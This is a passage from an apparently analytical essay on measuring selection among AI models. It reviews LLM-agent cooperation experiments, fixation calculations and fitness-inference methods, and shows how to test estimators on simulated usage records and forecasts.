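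Generous agents may have done better and so passed on their strategies, or Claude may have made strategies more generous when it rewrote them. Claude's best run shows signs of both. Selection favored generous agents in six generations, and new agents often gave more than the survivors whose advice they had read. With GPT-4o, new agents often gave less. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge they can't rule out a bias in rewriting and suggest comparing new agents' strategies against a fixed background population.

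Choosing the survivors at random would be another good control. New agents read in their instructions that the advice came from the best-performing half of the previous generation. The control would have to keep that statement, even though it would no longer be true, because removing it might change how the model rewrites the advice.

Other researchers calculate the outcome of selection without letting any agent reproduce. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, studied a game in which six players each start with 40 units and contribute 0, 2 or 4 of them to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe may destroy everyone's savings. The researchers had five commercial and open models play in different combinations and measured their average payoffs. They then calculated the probability that each model would take over a population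 in which one agent copies another with probability

1/(1 + e^(−βΔf))

Here Δf is the other agent's payoff advantage and β is the strength of selection.

With β set to 1, as in the main analysis, an agent has an 88 percent chance of copying a rival that earns 2 units more. With β at 0.1, the chance is 55 percent, close to the 50 percent expected if payoffs had no effect. The payoffs come from real games, but β is an assumption. The winning model could change when selection was weak or when the researchers removed one of the candidates.

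The calculated winner also depended on population size. In a population of six, where everyone plays in the same game, the calculation favored Qwen3-235B. It contributed least relative to the others, and within one game, whoever contributes less earns more. In a population of 30 that forms random groups of six, the calculation favored Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always contributed exactly its fair share, when the risk of catastrophe was moderate or high. The winner changed at a population of just seven or eight.

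*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) found that imitation of successful agents led to selfishness and low payoffs in larger groups. This does not necessarily contradict Huynh and colleagues' result, because the 2026 study increased the number of players in each game from 4 to 64, whereas they kept it at six. Both results depend on an assumed rule for who copies whom. To apply either to a real market, we would need to observe how firms and users choose models.

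### From the laboratory to markets run by firms

Real markets differ from these experiments in ways that affect the strength and even the direction of selection. Agents in the token condition earned 100 units for any answer, right or wrong. Most customers would leave a service that was wrong 90 percent of the time, at least if they could check the answers. Pilgrim and colleagues make a similar point, but note that in some fields people can't check or don't bother to.

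Survival also works differently. An artificial agent went bankrupt when its own money ran out, but a company can use investors' money to keep an unprofitable model running, or withdraw a profitable one to make room for its successor. Companies also have much more information about the market than the rewriting model had. A developer who noticed that cheap answers had become inaccurate could retrain the model or change its price, and competitors could copy the solution. Much of the change would then come from decisions developers make between versions, which the experiment excluded by design.

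The laboratory results therefore show that simple payment rules can be enough to make harmful traits spread among agents. We can't use the 84-percentage-point gap between the two markets to estimate how strongly customers select for accuracy among commercial models. Researchers could run the experiment ten times from the same starting point, but they can observe only one history of the AI market.

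### When fitness inference fails

Estimating several traits' effects from a single history can be difficult even when the records are perfect. Zeng and colleagues simulated populations of 1,000 individuals over 30 generations, where each individual's genome had 25 sites with two possible states each. They tested two methods. Marginal path likelihood (MPL) allows for drift but assumes that the sites' effects on fitness add together. Transient quasi-linkage equilibrium (tQLE) ignores drift but allows for interactions between pairs of sites.

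When the true effects were additive, both methods generally ranked the genomes well, though they ranked the fittest 5 percent less reliably when selection was weak. Stronger selection improved the ranking, but both methods underestimated the largest effects. An analyst could therefore identify the most favored trait but understate how quickly it would spread.

Interactions caused much larger errors. The table shows the correlation between the true and estimated fitness ranks, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Interaction strength was the same in all three rows.

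| Typical effect of one site | All genomes, MPL | All genomes, tQLE | Fittest 5%, MPL | Fittest 5%, tQLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.39 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.46 |

In the first row, interactions would account for about two-thirds of the variation in fitness among random genomes. A typical interaction had a strength of only 0.002, compared with 0.005, but 25 sites form 300 pairs. In the last row, MPL ranked the whole population well but could hardly order the fittest genomes.

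AI models' traits probably interact too. A long memory may attract users only if the model is also cheap, and refusals may put off programmers but reassure hospitals. A method that adds up separate effects would miss these interactions, so it could rank most models correctly but fail on the few leading ones that matter most. Combining data from about five simulated histories made tQLE considerably more accurate, but analysts of the AI market have only one history to use.

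### Testing an estimator on simulated records

An analyst can use simulation to find out how well a method copes with the faults in real usage records. The test has four steps:

1. Simulate the shares of several models with known selection coefficients, such as 0, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.20 per week. *Frequency dynamics predict viral fitness, antigenic relationships and epidemic growth* gives a formula for shares when relative fitness changes over time, which could represent price cuts or aging models. Simulating customers of different sizes, not individual tokens, makes the chance fluctuations more realistic.
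2. Add the faults described in "Obtaining usable records of use and descent". For example, remove parents from some models' records, delay some uploads and add automated downloads.
3. Run the whole analysis on the damaged records, including the cleaning, without using the true values.
4. Repeat this many times and calculate the bias and the interval coverage. Bias is the average estimate minus the true value. Coverage is the fraction of repetitions in which the reported interval contains the true value.

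Suppose the true *s* is 0.05 per week and 1,000 repetitions give an average estimate of 0.042, a bias of −0.008. If the 95 percent interval contains 0.05 in only 700 repetitions, the coverage is 70 percent and the intervals are too narrow. Runs with an *s* of zero are a neutral control. If 200 of 1,000 such runs appear to show selection, the method gives false alarms four times as often as a 5 percent threshold allows.

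The effect of a data fault depends on which model's count it changes. Suppose an old model gets a steady 1,000 downloads a week, while a new one starts at 250 and grows at a continuous rate of 0.05 per week for 20 weeks. If automated tests add 1,000 downloads a week to the new model, its recorded weekly count rises from 1,250 to 1,680, and the estimated *s* falls from 0.05 to about 0.015. Adding the same 1,000 downloads to the old model instead would leave the estimate at 0.05, because the old model's count would still be flat.

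Missing parent records can cause an error of the same size. If we count derived models instead of downloads, and the fraction of developers who name the new model as the parent falls from 50 to 25 percent over those 20 weeks, an *s* of 0.05 will again appear as about 0.015. The analyst can't identify the cause from the estimate alone, so they should simulate each fault separately before combining them.

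Simulations can also reveal errors caused by how people classify the data. *Analysis of 6.4 million SARS-CoV-2 genomes identifies mutations associated with fitness* found a modest upward trend in fitness over time, but simulations showed that assigning viruses to named lineages could produce part of that trend. A similar error could arise if analysts gave a group of AI models its own family name only after it had become popular.

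A simulation covers only the faults the analyst thought to include. The true rates of those faults are also uncertain, so the test is worth repeating with, say, 40, 60 and 80 percent of parents missing. If the bias changes a lot across that range, the real records can't support a precise estimate.

### Forecasting weeks the method has not seen

Forecasts can test a method even when the true fitness is unknown. The analyst estimates *s* from the earlier weeks, predicts the shares in later weeks and compares the predictions with what happened. *Fitness models provide accurate short-term forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant frequency* introduces a framework for evaluating such forecasts in real time. For a fair test, the method should use only the records available on the forecast date, because later versions may include delayed uploads or corrections.

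A no-change forecast, which assumes that every share stays at its latest value, is a useful baseline. The OpenRouter figures in "Estimating a selection coefficient from changing shares" give a rough example. If closed models had kept gaining at their earlier rate, a constant *s* of about 0.024 per week, their share of tokens would have grown from about two-thirds in late November 2025 to about 76 percent by mid-April 2026. The actual share was 51.6 percent, so the constant-*s* forecast was off by about 25 points and the no-change forecast by about 15.

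One forecast can fail because of an unexpected release, so the analyst should repeat the test from many starting weeks and compare the average errors. It also helps to report errors separately for one, four and twelve weeks ahead, since a method may beat the baseline only over short periods.

A close fit to past data cannot replace this test. Bhandari and colleagues judged their growth curve for Hugging Face models mainly by how well it matched past counts. *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited* (2021) tested the original version of that curve on scientific citations. For one representative paper, the curve predicted later citations accurately, but so did a naive forecast. For another, every method failed badly over the long term.

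Even a method that beats the baseline may not be measuring users' preferences. If a developer moves 2 percent of its customers to a new version every week, the new version's share will be easy to predict even though no customer chose it.
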